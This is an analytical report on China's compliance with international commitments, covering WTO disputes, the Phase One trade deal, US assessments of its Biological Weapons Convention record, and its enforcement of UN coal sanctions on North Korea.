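China spent 15 years negotiating its entry to the WTO and accepted stricter terms than most members. It promised to lower its tariffs and to open industries such as banking, insurance and telecommunications to foreign firms by fixed dates. According to a 2018 Chinese government white paper, China had made all the promised tariff cuts by 2010, lowering the average tariff from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.8%. Importers know what tariffs they pay, so a false claim about the cuts would not have lasted long.

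Several promises went beyond what WTO rules ask of most members:

- Most members may tax their exports. China agreed to abolish export duties on everything except 84 listed products.
- China agreed not to make its approval of imports or foreign investment depend on the transfer of technology to Chinese firms.
- It agreed to keep trade-distorting support for each crop within 8.5% of the crop's value, while other developing countries may go up to 10%.
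- For 15 years, it let other members treat it as a non-market economy when they set anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices. This usually made the duties higher.

### A promise or an expectation?

China's WTO accession documents contain no promise to become a market economy, though many American politicians expected membership to turn it into one. The closest they come is two broad clauses that require China to let market forces set the prices of traded goods and its state-owned companies to buy and sell on purely commercial grounds. A government could meet both requirements and still own the country's largest banks and companies. In China's first twenty years as a member, no government tested either clause in a dispute.

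In January 2018, the Trump administration said the United States had erred in supporting China's entry "on terms that have proven to be ineffective", according to the South China Morning Post's *US support for China's 2001 WTO entry a mistake, Trump administration says*. That criticizes the bargain more than China's conduct under it. *Comments to USTR Section 301 China's Implementation of POA Commitments* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, goes further and argues that China "has clearly failed to fulfill" its entry commitments, especially on national treatment, non-discrimination and reciprocity. China has lost cases over national treatment, a written rule against taxing or regulating imports more harshly than local goods, but a member can't really breach reciprocity, which is a principle for negotiations.

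The anti-dumping clause led to a similar disagreement. When the 15 years ended in December 2016, the United States and the European Union (EU) kept using the special method. The United States argued that members had expected China to become a market economy first, while China argued that the two sides had simply agreed on an end date. China filed complaints against both but did not pursue either to a ruling.

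### How a dispute runs

A complaint begins with at least 60 days of talks. If they fail, a panel hears the case, and either side can appeal. The losing member then gets a "reasonable period", normally no more than 15 months, to change or withdraw the measure. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, another panel can decide. If it still doesn't comply, the winner may raise tariffs against it, up to the value of the trade it is blocking.

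The WTO doesn't make a losing government pay for past damage. A government can therefore break a rule for three or four years, lose the case, withdraw the measure by the deadline and count as having complied.

By 1 October 2021, other WTO members had filed 47 complaints against China. Several governments often complain about the same measure, so these covered 34 separate matters. China had settled 15, and had lost another 12 at least in part and acted on the rulings. Six were still in progress and one had lapsed.

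Among the finished matters, China's only major failure to comply concerned films. After losing a case about its state monopoly on importing books, music and films, China opened book and music imports, at least on paper, but kept film imports under state control. In 2012 it offered the United States a larger yearly quota of films instead.

| Measure | Complaint | Final ruling | What happened next |
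|---|---|---|---|
| Extra charge on car parts | March 2006 | January 2009 | Repealed in August 2009 |
| Limits on foreign card networks | September 2010 | August 2012 | First foreign-backed network licensed in June 2020 |
| Duties on American chicken | September 2011 | September 2013 | Lifted in February 2018 |
| Export limits on rare earths | March 2012 | August 2014 | Ended by May 2015 |
| Grain price support | September 2016 | April 2019 | China said it had complied in June 2020; the US disagreed |
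| Court orders in patent disputes | February 2022 | July 2025 | Arbitrators gave China 90 days to comply |

### Rare earths: obeying the ruling after years of benefit

In 2010 China mined well over 90% of the world's rare earths. It taxed their export and set yearly export quotas, which it cut by about 40% that year. Prices abroad soared while factories in China could still buy the metals cheaply, which gave foreign manufacturers a reason to move there.

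China defended its export duties and quotas as conservation, but the WTO's judges rejected this. The rare-earth products in the dispute were not on China's list of 84 exceptions, and its accession terms did not allow it to justify export duties on environmental grounds. The quotas did not qualify as conservation because they restricted foreign buyers without a matching limit on Chinese ones. China ended the quotas in January 2015 and the duties that May, by the deadline.

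Beijing can't have been in much doubt that the rare-earth duties broke WTO rules. In February 2012, WTO members had adopted a ruling against Chinese export duties on other raw materials, including bauxite and zinc, after the judges rejected the same kind of defence. China kept the rare-earth duties for three more years. In 2016 the United States and the EU filed new complaints about export restrictions on further raw materials, and China quickly removed those as well.

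This looks like a deliberate choice by the central government, because it openly maintained a policy that conflicted with a fairly clear rule. But it dropped the policy when it lost the case. That had become easier to do, since exporters had not filled the quotas for several years.

### Electronic payments: new rules and a long wait

American card companies wanted to process yuan payments in China, where UnionPay, a network owned by Chinese banks, dominated the market. The United States said China had promised to open this business by December 2006, but China said its commitments did not cover it.

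The panel decided that they did and that several Chinese rules discriminated against foreign networks. The United States did not win everything. As JD Supra's *WTO Panel Issues Report on China* explains, the panel rejected its claim that Chinese regulations gave UnionPay a monopoly over domestic-currency transactions. China accepted the ruling, a decision that the US trade representative welcomed in USTR's *United States Wins Dispute Over China's Discrimination Against U.S. Financial Services Companies* (2012). (USTR is the Office of the United States Trade Representative.)

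China repealed the discriminatory rules in 2013, but foreign networks also needed a licence, and China had no procedure for granting one until 2016. American Express received its licence in June 2020 and Mastercard in November 2023, both through joint ventures with Chinese partners. By then most Chinese shoppers were paying with their phones through Alipay and WeChat Pay. In an April 2025 white paper printed in Chongqing Daily (2025), the Chinese government cited both companies as evidence of its openness but did not list Visa, the third large American network.

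The original dispute was a real disagreement about what China had promised, but that doesn't explain the delay after China accepted the panel's ruling in 2012. A central bank that wanted foreign competitors in the market could have written a licensing procedure much faster.

### Grain support: changing the quantity in the formula

Beijing sets minimum prices for wheat and rice and has state companies buy grain if the market price falls too low. The WTO measures this kind of support with a formula:

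support = (minimum price − fixed reference price) × eligible quantity

The reference price comes from the late 1990s. The eligible quantity is the grain that farmers could sell at the minimum price, even if they sell it elsewhere. China argued that only grain the state had bought should count. The panel disagreed and found that China had exceeded its 8.5% limit for wheat and rice in every year from 2012 to 2015.

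In 2020 China capped how much grain its state buyers would take at the minimum price, with a limit of 37 million tonnes for wheat. Suppose the national wheat crop is 130 million tonnes and worth 300 billion yuan, and the minimum price is 600 yuan a tonne above the reference price. If 110 million tonnes are eligible, support is 66 billion yuan, or 22% of the crop's value. With the cap and the same minimum price, support is 22.2 billion yuan, or 7.4%, which is within the WTO limit.

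The ceiling still limits what the state could spend in a bad year, but it changes little for farmers if state buyers would not have needed more than 37 million tonnes anyway. The United States did not accept that China had complied and asked for permission to retaliate. China lowered its minimum price for wheat between 2017 and 2020, then raised it back to its 2017 level by 2024.

### Court orders in patent disputes

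The EU's case over court orders concerned patents on technology that every phone needs, such as 5G. Owners of these patents often sue phone makers in several countries at once. In 2020 Chinese courts began ordering owners not to pursue such lawsuits abroad or enforce the resulting rulings, with fines of up to 1 million yuan a day for disobeying. The EU complained that this kept European companies from defending their patents in European courts.

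China had not published a rule about these orders, so the EU had to show that an unwritten policy existed. The EU relied on five orders from 2020, including one from China's highest court, and on supportive statements by Chinese officials. The panel agreed that the policy existed but rejected the EU's main claims about it. In July 2025, appeal arbitrators overturned much of that result and found that the policy interfered with patent owners' rights in other countries.

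The obligation was open to dispute, since two sets of WTO adjudicators read the same treaty differently. China also deserves some credit for helping to make an appeal possible. The WTO's regular appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, and China had joined the EU and others in a substitute arrangement. But China has also used the breakdown to keep a ruling from taking effect. When a panel rejected its complaint about American tariffs on solar panels, China appealed to the regular body, which had no members to hear the case.

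China's compliance will be hard to check because there is no written rule to repeal. The best evidence would be whether Chinese courts issue more such orders. In January 2025 the EU filed another complaint, about Chinese courts setting worldwide royalty rates for patents without the owners' consent.

### How much is compliance with rulings worth?

Scholars mostly find that China has a good record of complying with WTO rulings. Zhou and Kong write in *The misconceptions about China's WTO compliance untenable*, a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, that China has carried out rulings in a "timely and satisfactory fashion". The Cato Institute study by Bacchus, Lester and Zhu was more cautious but also favourable. Blustein (2017) found in *China Inc. in the WTO Dock* that Beijing "generally complies when it loses". *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?*, from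 the Washington think tank CSIS, calls China's compliance "mixed".

"Timely" is the weak part of Zhou and Kong's claim. Lester and Zhu (2018) record in *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It* that China charged 25% on imported parts that could be assembled into a complete car, compared with its normal 10% tariff on parts. China repealed the charge within months of the final ruling, but about three and a half years after the first complaint. In that time, its protected car industry kept growing and became the second largest in the world.

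The chicken case took even longer. China imposed duties on American chicken in 2010 and lost at the WTO in 2013. It then reinvestigated the imports, kept duties in place and lost again. When it lifted the duties in February 2018, it complained that Washington was undermining the dispute system, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *China jabs U.S. for using WTO dispute settlement as it complies*. Other members, including the United States, have used similar delays, and China has published annual reports on American violations since 2023, according to its commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2025).

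The legal scholar Timothy Webster made a different criticism in *Paper Compliance*. In the abstract (International Law Reporter, 2013), he acknowledges China's "strong record of compliance" but argues that changing a law doesn't guarantee a change in practice. The payments case strongly supports him, because in 2013 China could point to new rules even though no American network could yet enter the market. The grain case also supports him to the extent that the new ceiling left actual purchases unchanged. The rare earths case fits much less well, because ending the duties and quotas removed real costs for foreign buyers.

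Wu (2016), in *The "China, Inc." Challenge to Global Trade Governance*, argues that the larger problem is the rules themselves. Their drafters did not foresee an economy in which the state owns the main banks and the Communist Party chooses the heads of large state companies, yet private firms compete fiercely. He writes in his abstract, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, that the WTO can deal well with "only a limited range of disputes", mainly those over Chinese policies that resemble other countries'.

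China's wins and losses in trade disputes reveal little about its economic system as a whole, for the reason Wu gives. An export tax is easy to judge, but judging a cheap loan from a state bank requires deciding whether the bank is acting as part of the government. Other governments have also never tried using the clauses on market prices and state companies, though they have won changes to many Chinese subsidies that took familiar forms, such as export grants for well-known brands. It is therefore hard to tell how much the rules could have done.

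USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (March 2026) assesses "Adoption of Market-Oriented Principles" and "Compliance with WTO Rules" under separate headings. Its specific concerns include technology transfer, export restraints and, more than 13 years after the payments ruling, electronic payments. An earlier USTR report, quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, calls China's compliance poor but attributes the "vast majority of the harm" to its state-led economy rather than to breaches of WTO rules. If that is right, most of the American grievance is about matters the accession terms did not settle, so it is weak evidence that China breaks its word.

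Chinese officials and business groups, in turn, sometimes go too far in defending China's record. Inside U.S. Trade's *Chinese business rep* quotes Jian Tan of the China Chamber of International Commerce calling it "irrelevant" for USTR to cite lost cases as evidence of non-compliance. His objection is fair when the meaning of a promise was unclear, as with card payments, but not for the rare-earth duties, which China kept after judges had rejected its legal argument in an almost identical case.

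### The Phase One purchases

The Phase One agreement, which Washington and Beijing signed in January 2020, committed China to a much larger change in behavior than most of its climate targets do. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at its 2017 rate. Its purchases had to be about 50% above the 2017 level in the first year and about 80% above it in the second.

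In February 2022, Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, calculated that China had bought $288.8 billion of the covered exports, or 57% of the $502.4 billion it had committed to buy. If it had kept buying at the 2017 rate, the total would have been about $302 billion, so in Bown's words it bought "none of the extra $200 billion". It reached 83% of the target for farm goods, 59% for manufactured goods, 52% for services and 37% for energy.

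China clearly missed the target, but that doesn't show it never meant to try. The pandemic stopped most tourism and kept many students at home. Boeing's best-selling plane was grounded for much of the period, and low oil prices in 2020 made the dollar target harder to reach. The agreement also said purchases would follow market prices and commercial considerations, which gave China an argument for buying less. Still, the shortfall was too large for these problems to excuse all of it. China had accepted a target that would have been very hard to meet even in normal years.

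In *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the white paper that Chongqing Daily printed, China's State Council Information Office says the country "scrupulously honored" the agreement. On farm trade, the office cites favourable American government reports from 2020, which can't show whether China met a target that ran to the end of 2021.

The white paper's case is stronger on market access. It states that China opened its market to beef from more than 600 American companies and dairy products from more than 300, and that it let JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs run wholly owned securities firms. These were real changes, but in March 2025, weeks before the white paper came out, China let the registrations of hundreds of American beef plants lapse.

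Intellectual property promises have had a similar history. China IPR's *Regifting, Signaling and Implementation* (2026), by the lawyer Mark Cohen, compares the Phase One commitments with those China made in 2016 and with American complaints in 2026. "Regifting" refers to old promises that reappear as new concessions. Cohen adds that foreign companies may make little use of real improvements in China's system, partly because it isn't transparent. A new law can therefore have less effect than its text suggests, even when officials apply it.

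The United States did not open a formal investigation of the Phase One trade deal until October 2025. In February 2026, China's commerce ministry urged the United States to take an "objective, rational view" and stop "shifting blame", according to Xinhua's *China hopes U.S. will view implementation of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally* (2026).

### The rare-earth promises of 2025 and 2026

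China restricted rare-earth exports again in April 2025, ten years after it ended its duties and quotas on them. It began requiring an export licence for seven rare earths after Trump announced steep new tariffs. The earlier WTO ruling does not settle whether the licences are legal, because it dealt with duties and quotas, and China justifies the licences on security grounds.

In Geneva that May, China agreed to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. American officials expected shipments to resume quickly. China kept the licences. Because they applied to every country, it did not regard them as a countermeasure against the United States. By the end of the month, Trump was accusing China of breaking the deal.

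China announced much wider controls in October 2025. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, it agreed to suspend them for a year. The White House said China would also issue general licences for American customers, which would in effect lift its earlier controls. China's published announcement suspended only the October measures, and the April licensing system stayed in place.

The September 2026 undertaking is vaguer still. The Associated Press reported that the leaders extended their trade truce by two months, and that the White House said the two sides were working to ensure that "shipment levels return to appropriate levels". The American statement does not define "appropriate", so even an exact count of shipments would not show whether China had kept its word. The promise to buy American coal is easier to check because, according to the White House, China agreed to import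 at least 10 million tonnes in 2027 and 2028.

### Who made these decisions?

Failures by local governments explain very little of this record. National ministries set export quotas, import duties and grain prices, and the central bank licenses card networks. The central government mostly did not hide these policies, so most of the lost cases involved no deliberate evasion. When Beijing lost, it usually changed the measure, but often as late and as narrowly as the rules allowed.

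Pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology is the main exception. Besides the 2001 promise, a Chinese law that took effect in 2020 bans officials from using administrative means to force such transfers. American officials are still asking China to stop such pressure "at all levels of government", according to the National Law Review. A city official who wants a factory to share its designs has local reasons to ask and need not put the request in writing. Weak local enforcement is therefore a plausible explanation here, although national industrial plans also give the official good reason to expect Beijing's approval.

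Subsidies are also hard to observe. In 2019 China said it had reported all its subsidies to the WTO, but in 2021 WTO staff still found the information on industrial support badly inadequate, partly because so much of that support passes through state companies.

Informal orders leave even less evidence. In 2020, during a political quarrel with Australia, Chinese officials reportedly told state-owned importers to stop buying Australian coal. Ships waited for months off Chinese ports, but Beijing never published a ban that Australia could challenge.

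## Biological Weapons Convention declarations and US assessments

A secret biological weapons programme is harder to detect than a new tariff, and outsiders may never notice it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which China joined in 1984, bans such programmes but has no inspectors to look for them. The United States believes that China ran one for decades and has never admitted it. The United States also has doubts about some of China's current military research. China denies ever having had a biological weapons programme.

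### A ban on purposes

The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It had 190 members in 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Under Article I, members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also may not have equipment designed to deliver such agents as weapons. Article II requires members to destroy any such agents or equipment they already have, or convert them to peaceful use.

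The convention bans biological agents according to their purpose, so the same vial can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. Vaccine makers have to grow dangerous germs, and armies need toxins to test antidotes and masks. A list of banned materials would have blocked some of this work and missed any agent discovered later. But a ban based on purpose is much harder to check, because finding the material doesn't establish a breach. An investigator also needs evidence of intent, such as quantities too large for medical research, delivery equipment or military plans for using the agent. It is also unclear where the ban begins, because Article I covers development but doesn't mention research.

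The negotiators left inspections out of the convention partly because the Soviet Union would not accept them. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969 and saw little military value in biological weapons, so it did not insist. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for a consultation meeting or complain to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States both have vetoes. The UN Secretary-General can send investigators to examine the possible use of a biological weapon, but not suspected secret production.

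This gave other members little protection from the Soviet Union, which kept what the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* calls an "enormous offensive biological weapons program" after ratifying the treaty. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

### The annual declarations

Since 1987, members have exchanged information every year to make up for some of the missing checks. They call these declarations confidence-building measures, and expanded them in 1991. The forms ask each government for:

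- its highest-security laboratories and its biodefence programmes, including their sites and funding
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- its policy on publishing biological research
- relevant laws and regulations
- offensive and defensive biological programmes it has run since 1946
- factories that make vaccines.

Filing a declaration is a political commitment, so a government that leaves out a laboratory breaks a promise but does not violate the treaty, and no one checks the declarations. More than 110 members, about 60% of the total, filed in 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). Only about a third of those that file make their declarations public, and China generally has not. Most of what outsiders know about the contents of China's declarations comes from American descriptions.

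China has filed a declaration every year since 1989, a better record than most members have. North Korea has filed once, in 1990, to declare that it had nothing to report. But filing on time is easy, and it is weak evidence that the forms are complete. Russia also files, regularly reporting "nothing new to declare" about biodefence research, yet the State Department considers its forms misleading.

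### What the United States concluded in April 2025

The State Department publishes an annual compliance report with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence. In the April 2025 edition, it concludes that China "previously engaged in activities with potential BW [biological weapons or warfare] applications", including research on toxins for potential military purposes, which raises concerns about compliance with Article I. It also says it "does not have sufficient information to determine" whether China eliminated its old programme, as Article II requires.

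The department assesses that this programme was offensive and ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s. It defines a biological warfare programme as "leadership-approved", so it is alleging that China's leadership approved this one. It says "historical information suggests" that China produced biological weapons at facilities in Beijing and Lingbao. China has never identified these facilities or disclosed an offensive programme in its forms.

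The dates determine which promises China might have broken. The department says the production at the two sites took place "prior to China signing the BWC in 1972", but the People's Republic did not join until 1984. Production before 1972 would not have violated the convention, though leaving it off the forms later would have broken the political commitment to declare past programmes. A programme that continued from 1984 to the late 1980s would have violated Article I, but the department doesn't describe what China did in those years.

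On Article II, the department writes that no available information demonstrates that China destroyed or converted the material from its programme. But the convention doesn't require members to prove this, and a country that never had a programme would have no such evidence.

The department reports that Chinese military medical institutions worked in 2024 on toxins and biotechnology with possible weapons uses. China's forms omit marine toxin research at Chinese institutions. The omission could be an attempt to hide weapons work. China could also argue that the research is medical and does not belong on a biodefence form, in which case the disagreement would be partly about what China is obliged to declare. The department adds that China could probably use publicly available AI tools for weapons-related biology, but any country with competent biologists could do the same.

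The U.S. State Department (2023) wrote that unresolved questions about the origins of COVID-19 did not raise a compliance issue under the convention. It also reported that US intelligence agencies judged that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon.

### How the finding changed after 1993

The department uses "violation" when it has decided that a country broke its obligations, and "compliance concern" when it has reason for doubt but the facts or the law are too uncertain for a decision. Its 2025 finding on China is a compliance concern. In the same edition, it finds that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is in violation of Articles I and II.

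The US finding on China was once firmer. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, the 1993 report alleged that Chinese activities had continued after China joined the convention. In 2005 the State Department judged that China still had parts of an offensive capability, in violation of the treaty. By 2010 it reported only that China's work had possible military uses and that the evidence did not establish any banned activity. The 2018 report covered only Russia under the convention, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report on “Adherence to and Compliance”* (2019), but the 2019 report included China again.

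| Edition | Finding on China | Finding on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Activities raise concerns; unclear whether the old programme ended | Cannot conclude that Russia eliminated its old programme |
| 2021 | Concerns tied to Article I; unclear whether the old programme ended | Offensive programme continues, in violation |
| 2024 | Adds "possible development of toxins for military purposes" | Same |
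| 2025 | Refers to "research of toxins for potential military purposes"; names two sites | Same |

Between 2019 and 2021, the State Department went from doubting Russia's past compliance to finding it in current violation. A U.S. Congress bill quotes the 2021 findings on both countries. The department did not make the same change for China, although it could have done so every year and relations with Beijing were poor. This restraint makes its more limited claims about China somewhat more credible. It also had more evidence on Russia, including Yeltsin's admission and the renovation of a military institute that had once weaponized viruses.

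The wording on toxins, by contrast, became slightly weaker. The U.S. State Department (2024) wrote that China "continued to engage" in worrying activities, including possible development of toxins. A year later, the headline finding used the words "previously engaged" and "research". The newer wording is legally weaker because Article I bans development but does not mention research, although the department's 2025 analysis still describes work done in 2024. The department did not explain the change.

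Newspaper accounts can make the findings sound firmer than they are. The Washington Times (2020) summarised that year's State Department report as showing that China "is conducting clandestine biological weapons-related research", but every edition since 2019 has stated its finding as a concern. The Washington Times (2024) described marine toxins as a new American complaint, but the department had already mentioned them in 2023.

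American law requires the report every year, but no public edition for 2026 seems to have appeared by early December. The department puts some findings in secret annexes, so its full assessment of China could be harsher than the public one.

### China's answer and the dispute over verification

China says it complies with the convention and has never had an active biological weapons programme. After the State Department issued its findings in 2020, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian accused the United States of "fabricating" issues and of acting as "a judge or referee" over other countries, according to The Dispatch's *State Department Report Highlights World’s Deadliest Weapons*. China has also made its own accusations, mainly about American military laboratories and US-funded laboratories abroad. In November 2022, it was the only Security Council member to vote with Russia for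 an investigation of American biological activities in Ukraine.

China's better argument concerns verification. From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a legally binding protocol to add checks to the convention. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare certain facilities and accept visits to a random selection of them. Members could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious site. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies. That December it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the negotiations never resumed.

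Chinese diplomats still call for a binding protocol and blame Washington for its absence. They have a point, since the United States complains that it lacks information about China but turned down a system that would have provided some. The American objection was also reasonable, because inspectors would often have been unable to tell what fermenters and freezers were for. But their visits would have made it riskier to leave a large facility off the declaration forms.

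But China's support for verification is only modest evidence of its innocence. China was itself wary of intrusive visits during the 1990s negotiations, and since 2001 it has been able to call for a protocol without much risk of having to accept one. If Washington agreed to resume the negotiations, China's response to proposals for visiting military sites would be much more informative.

The American position has since changed. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, calls using AI promising but warns that hostile actors could modify the same algorithms to undermine both the treaty and the monitoring. AI could search research papers and trade records for information missing from a country's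 declarations. Verification would still require evidence of purpose, which governments hiding violations don't publish.

### Missed meetings and slow negotiations

American and Chinese officials discussed the convention in 2017 and 2018. They planned to meet by video in 2020, but the Chinese side did not appear, citing technical problems. According to The Washington Times (2021), this was the first time in four years that China had refused such a meeting. The United States proposed a new date in early 2022, and China cancelled again. By the end of that year, China had not agreed to another date.

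Contact resumed in November 2023, when the two governments held arms control talks in Washington and discussed compliance. American officials also complained at the meeting about false claims concerning US biological programmes. China suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. In November 2024, the United States raised its concerns about toxins at the annual conference of the chemical weapons treaty, which also covers toxins.

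Unofficial contacts have gone better. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have held biosecurity discussions. Their *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* (2026) reports "significant agreement" about the risks and asks governments to cooperate against misuse by non-state actors. Governments can agree to keep pathogens away from terrorists without discussing their own past programmes. They can also hold regional workshops on the convention without discussing them, such as the two that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China held with Southeast Asian countries in 2024 and 2025.

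In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening it, including on compliance and verification. They had hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it was still negotiating in August 2026, with five days of meetings left. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that negotiators made progress that month on a body to review new science but disagreed deeply about export controls on biological materials and technology. China has long objected to Western controls on these exports.

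On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Any recommendations from the group will go to a conference of all members in 2027. Even if that conference agrees to create a verification system, negotiating one would probably take years.

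### Weighing a secret accusation against a denial

Hardly any of the American evidence about the old programme is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 report for offering little evidence, and that criticism applies to the biological findings. The State Department names two cities but publishes no documents, photographs or testimony showing what happened there. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, wrote in a 1999 book that Soviet intelligence suspected China had a biological weapons facility near a nuclear test site in the north-west, but his account is second-hand and concerns neither of those cities.

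The United States, which makes the accusations against China, is also its rival, and its past accusations about biological weapons have a mixed record. It publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in 1984, eight years before Yeltsin admitted the programme. But before invading Iraq in 2003, it claimed that the country had an active biological weapons programme, and the investigators it sent afterwards concluded that Iraq had abandoned the programme by 1996. The State Department also reported in 2003 that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research effort. By 2010 it no longer found that Cuba was doing any banned work.

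China's denial, in turn, is weak evidence because both a guilty government and an innocent one would probably issue it. A simple rule shows how much it should change anyone's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a denial if guilty ÷ chance of a denial if innocent)

Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that China had a programme. If a guilty government would deny it 95% of the time and an innocent one always would, a denial lowers that belief only to 49%. A missed meeting is slightly stronger evidence. If a guilty government would skip it 60% of the time and an innocent one 40%, the belief rises from 50% to 60%. Even that increase may be too large for the missed meetings of 2020 and 2022, because China was refusing or limiting many contacts with Washington in those years.

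Omissions from the forms are similarly ambiguous. In 2001 the New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects that Washington had left off its own forms. The US government maintained that they were defensive and legal. China could likewise have left out toxin research to hide gaps in its defences, since describing what an army can defend against also helps an enemy identify its weaknesses.

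It seems more likely than not that China had an offensive biological weapons programme before it joined the BWC in 1984. Several major powers had one during the Cold War, China had reason to fear the Soviet Union, and US agencies have repeated the claim under presidents of both parties. China has also admitted to a past chemical weapons programme, under a treaty whose inspectors could check its declaration. The public evidence of a biological weapons programme after 1984 is much thinner, and the United States does not claim to have established that China has one today.

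If China did run a biological weapons programme after 1984, its national leadership almost certainly approved it, so weak local enforcement would be a very poor explanation. The false declarations that followed would be deliberate evasion by the state, and the breach would be one of the most serious in China's record. But this is still an allegation, so it should carry less weight than the measured CFC-11 emissions or the rare-earth duties that the WTO ruled illegal.

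### What would help to settle it

The easiest step for China would be to list its military toxin research on the biodefence form, naming the institutes involved and describing the work in general terms. If the research is defensive, as China's position implies, China could declare it without admitting wrongdoing. It could also publish its forms, as the United States does.

Admitting a past programme would be harder. China would have to contradict decades of denials while presenting itself as a victim of Japanese germ warfare in the Second World War. However, the United States and Britain have declared their past programmes, and China would not be admitting a treaty breach if its own had ended before 1984. If the programme never existed, China could invite foreign experts to the sites in Beijing and Lingbao. Access to records and former staff would be more useful, since the buildings might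 reveal little after half a century.

The United States could release more of its evidence about the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. Some of it may still expose intelligence methods, but protecting sources is a weaker reason for secrecy after forty years. The most useful evidence to release would be the basis for American agencies' belief that the programme continued after China joined the convention in 1984, because the charge of a treaty violation depends on that continuation. The United States could also request a formal consultation meeting under Article V, as Russia did over Ukraine in 2022. China would then have to answer specific questions in front of the other members, although it could refuse to give details.

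Mutual visits would test both governments, since China has demanded that the United States open its military laboratories. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed to such visits in 1992, after Yeltsin's admission, and began with civilian sites. The arrangement broke down within a few years because the three governments could not agree on access to Russia's military laboratories.

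## Enforcement of UN sanctions on North Korea

Outsiders know little about China's military laboratories, but they can follow its trade with North Korea month by month and see that Beijing enforces the UN's sanctions more strictly at some times than at others. China could have vetoed the sanctions resolutions of 2016 and 2017 in the UN Security Council, but it voted for all of them, and the UN Charter obliges members to carry them out.

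China also accounts for most of the trade that the sanctions restrict. In AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026), Joung Eun-lee of a South Korean state research institute puts China's share of North Korea's external trade at 96 to 98%. Beijing opposes North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, but it also fears what might follow if economic pressure brought down the North Korean government.

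### What the Security Council decided

| Date | Resolution | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 2270 | No imports of North Korean coal, except for "livelihood purposes" |
| November 2016 | 2321 | Coal capped at 1 million tonnes or $53.4 million for the rest of 2016, and 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million for 2017, whichever is lower |
| August 2017 | 2371 | No imports of coal, iron or seafood |
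| September 2017 | 2375 | No imports of textiles and, with few exceptions, no new work permits for North Koreans |
| December 2017 | 2397 | Refined fuel capped at 500,000 barrels a year and crude oil at 4 million; no sales of vehicles or industrial machinery to North Korea; workers sent home within 24 months |

Under the two caps, countries had to report their coal purchases every month, according to UN News' *Security Council strengthens measures against DPRK's nuclear, ballistic missile activities* (2016), and their refined fuel sales every 30 days, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017). Once the total reached 95% of a yearly cap, the UN would tell all members to stop buying the coal or selling the fuel.

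### How China handled the coal limits

The first coal restriction had almost no effect. The US Congressional Research Service's *Why Did March 2016 U.N. Sanctions Not Curb China's Imports of Coal* found that China imported 15.0 million tonnes from April to November 2016, 6.5% more than in the same months of 2015. China had itself negotiated an exception for livelihood purposes. Its commerce ministry and customs administration then let importers use it by signing a "letter of commitment", without defining what counted as livelihood. When reporters asked about the imports that November, the foreign ministry called them legal, a claim that was hard to disprove because the exception was so vague.

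Resolution 2321 replaced the vague wording with numerical limits on coal imports from North Korea, and China exceeded them in the first month. Brown reports in *Chinese Coal Imports from North Korea Surge in December, Despite Hard Sanctions* that China imported 2 million tonnes of coal in December 2016, worth $168 million. That was twice the permitted tonnage and more than three times the permitted value.

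China blamed a time lag between the resolution and its own rules, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Business Recorder reported that those rules exempted coal shipped before 11 December. At November's rate of 1.91 million tonnes a month, the first ten days of December would account for about 640,000 tonnes. The other 1.36 million tonnes of that month's imports, about three weeks' normal supply, would have had to be on ships or waiting at ports by 11 December. Traders may well have rushed to beat the deadline, but Beijing had written the exemption, and the UN cap covered all coal from 30 November.

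China imported another 2.6 million tonnes of coal in January and February 2017, worth about 58% of the year's limit, according to Congressional Research Service (2017). On 18 February it announced that it would suspend all further coal imports from the next day until the end of the year. This went further than resolution 2321 required, since China could still have bought about $170 million more. China Daily's *China suspends coal imports from DPRK* (2017) presented the suspension as carrying out the resolution. CSIS's *The Meaning of China’s Coal Ban on DPRK* called the decision a significant shift from China's habit of watering down sanctions.

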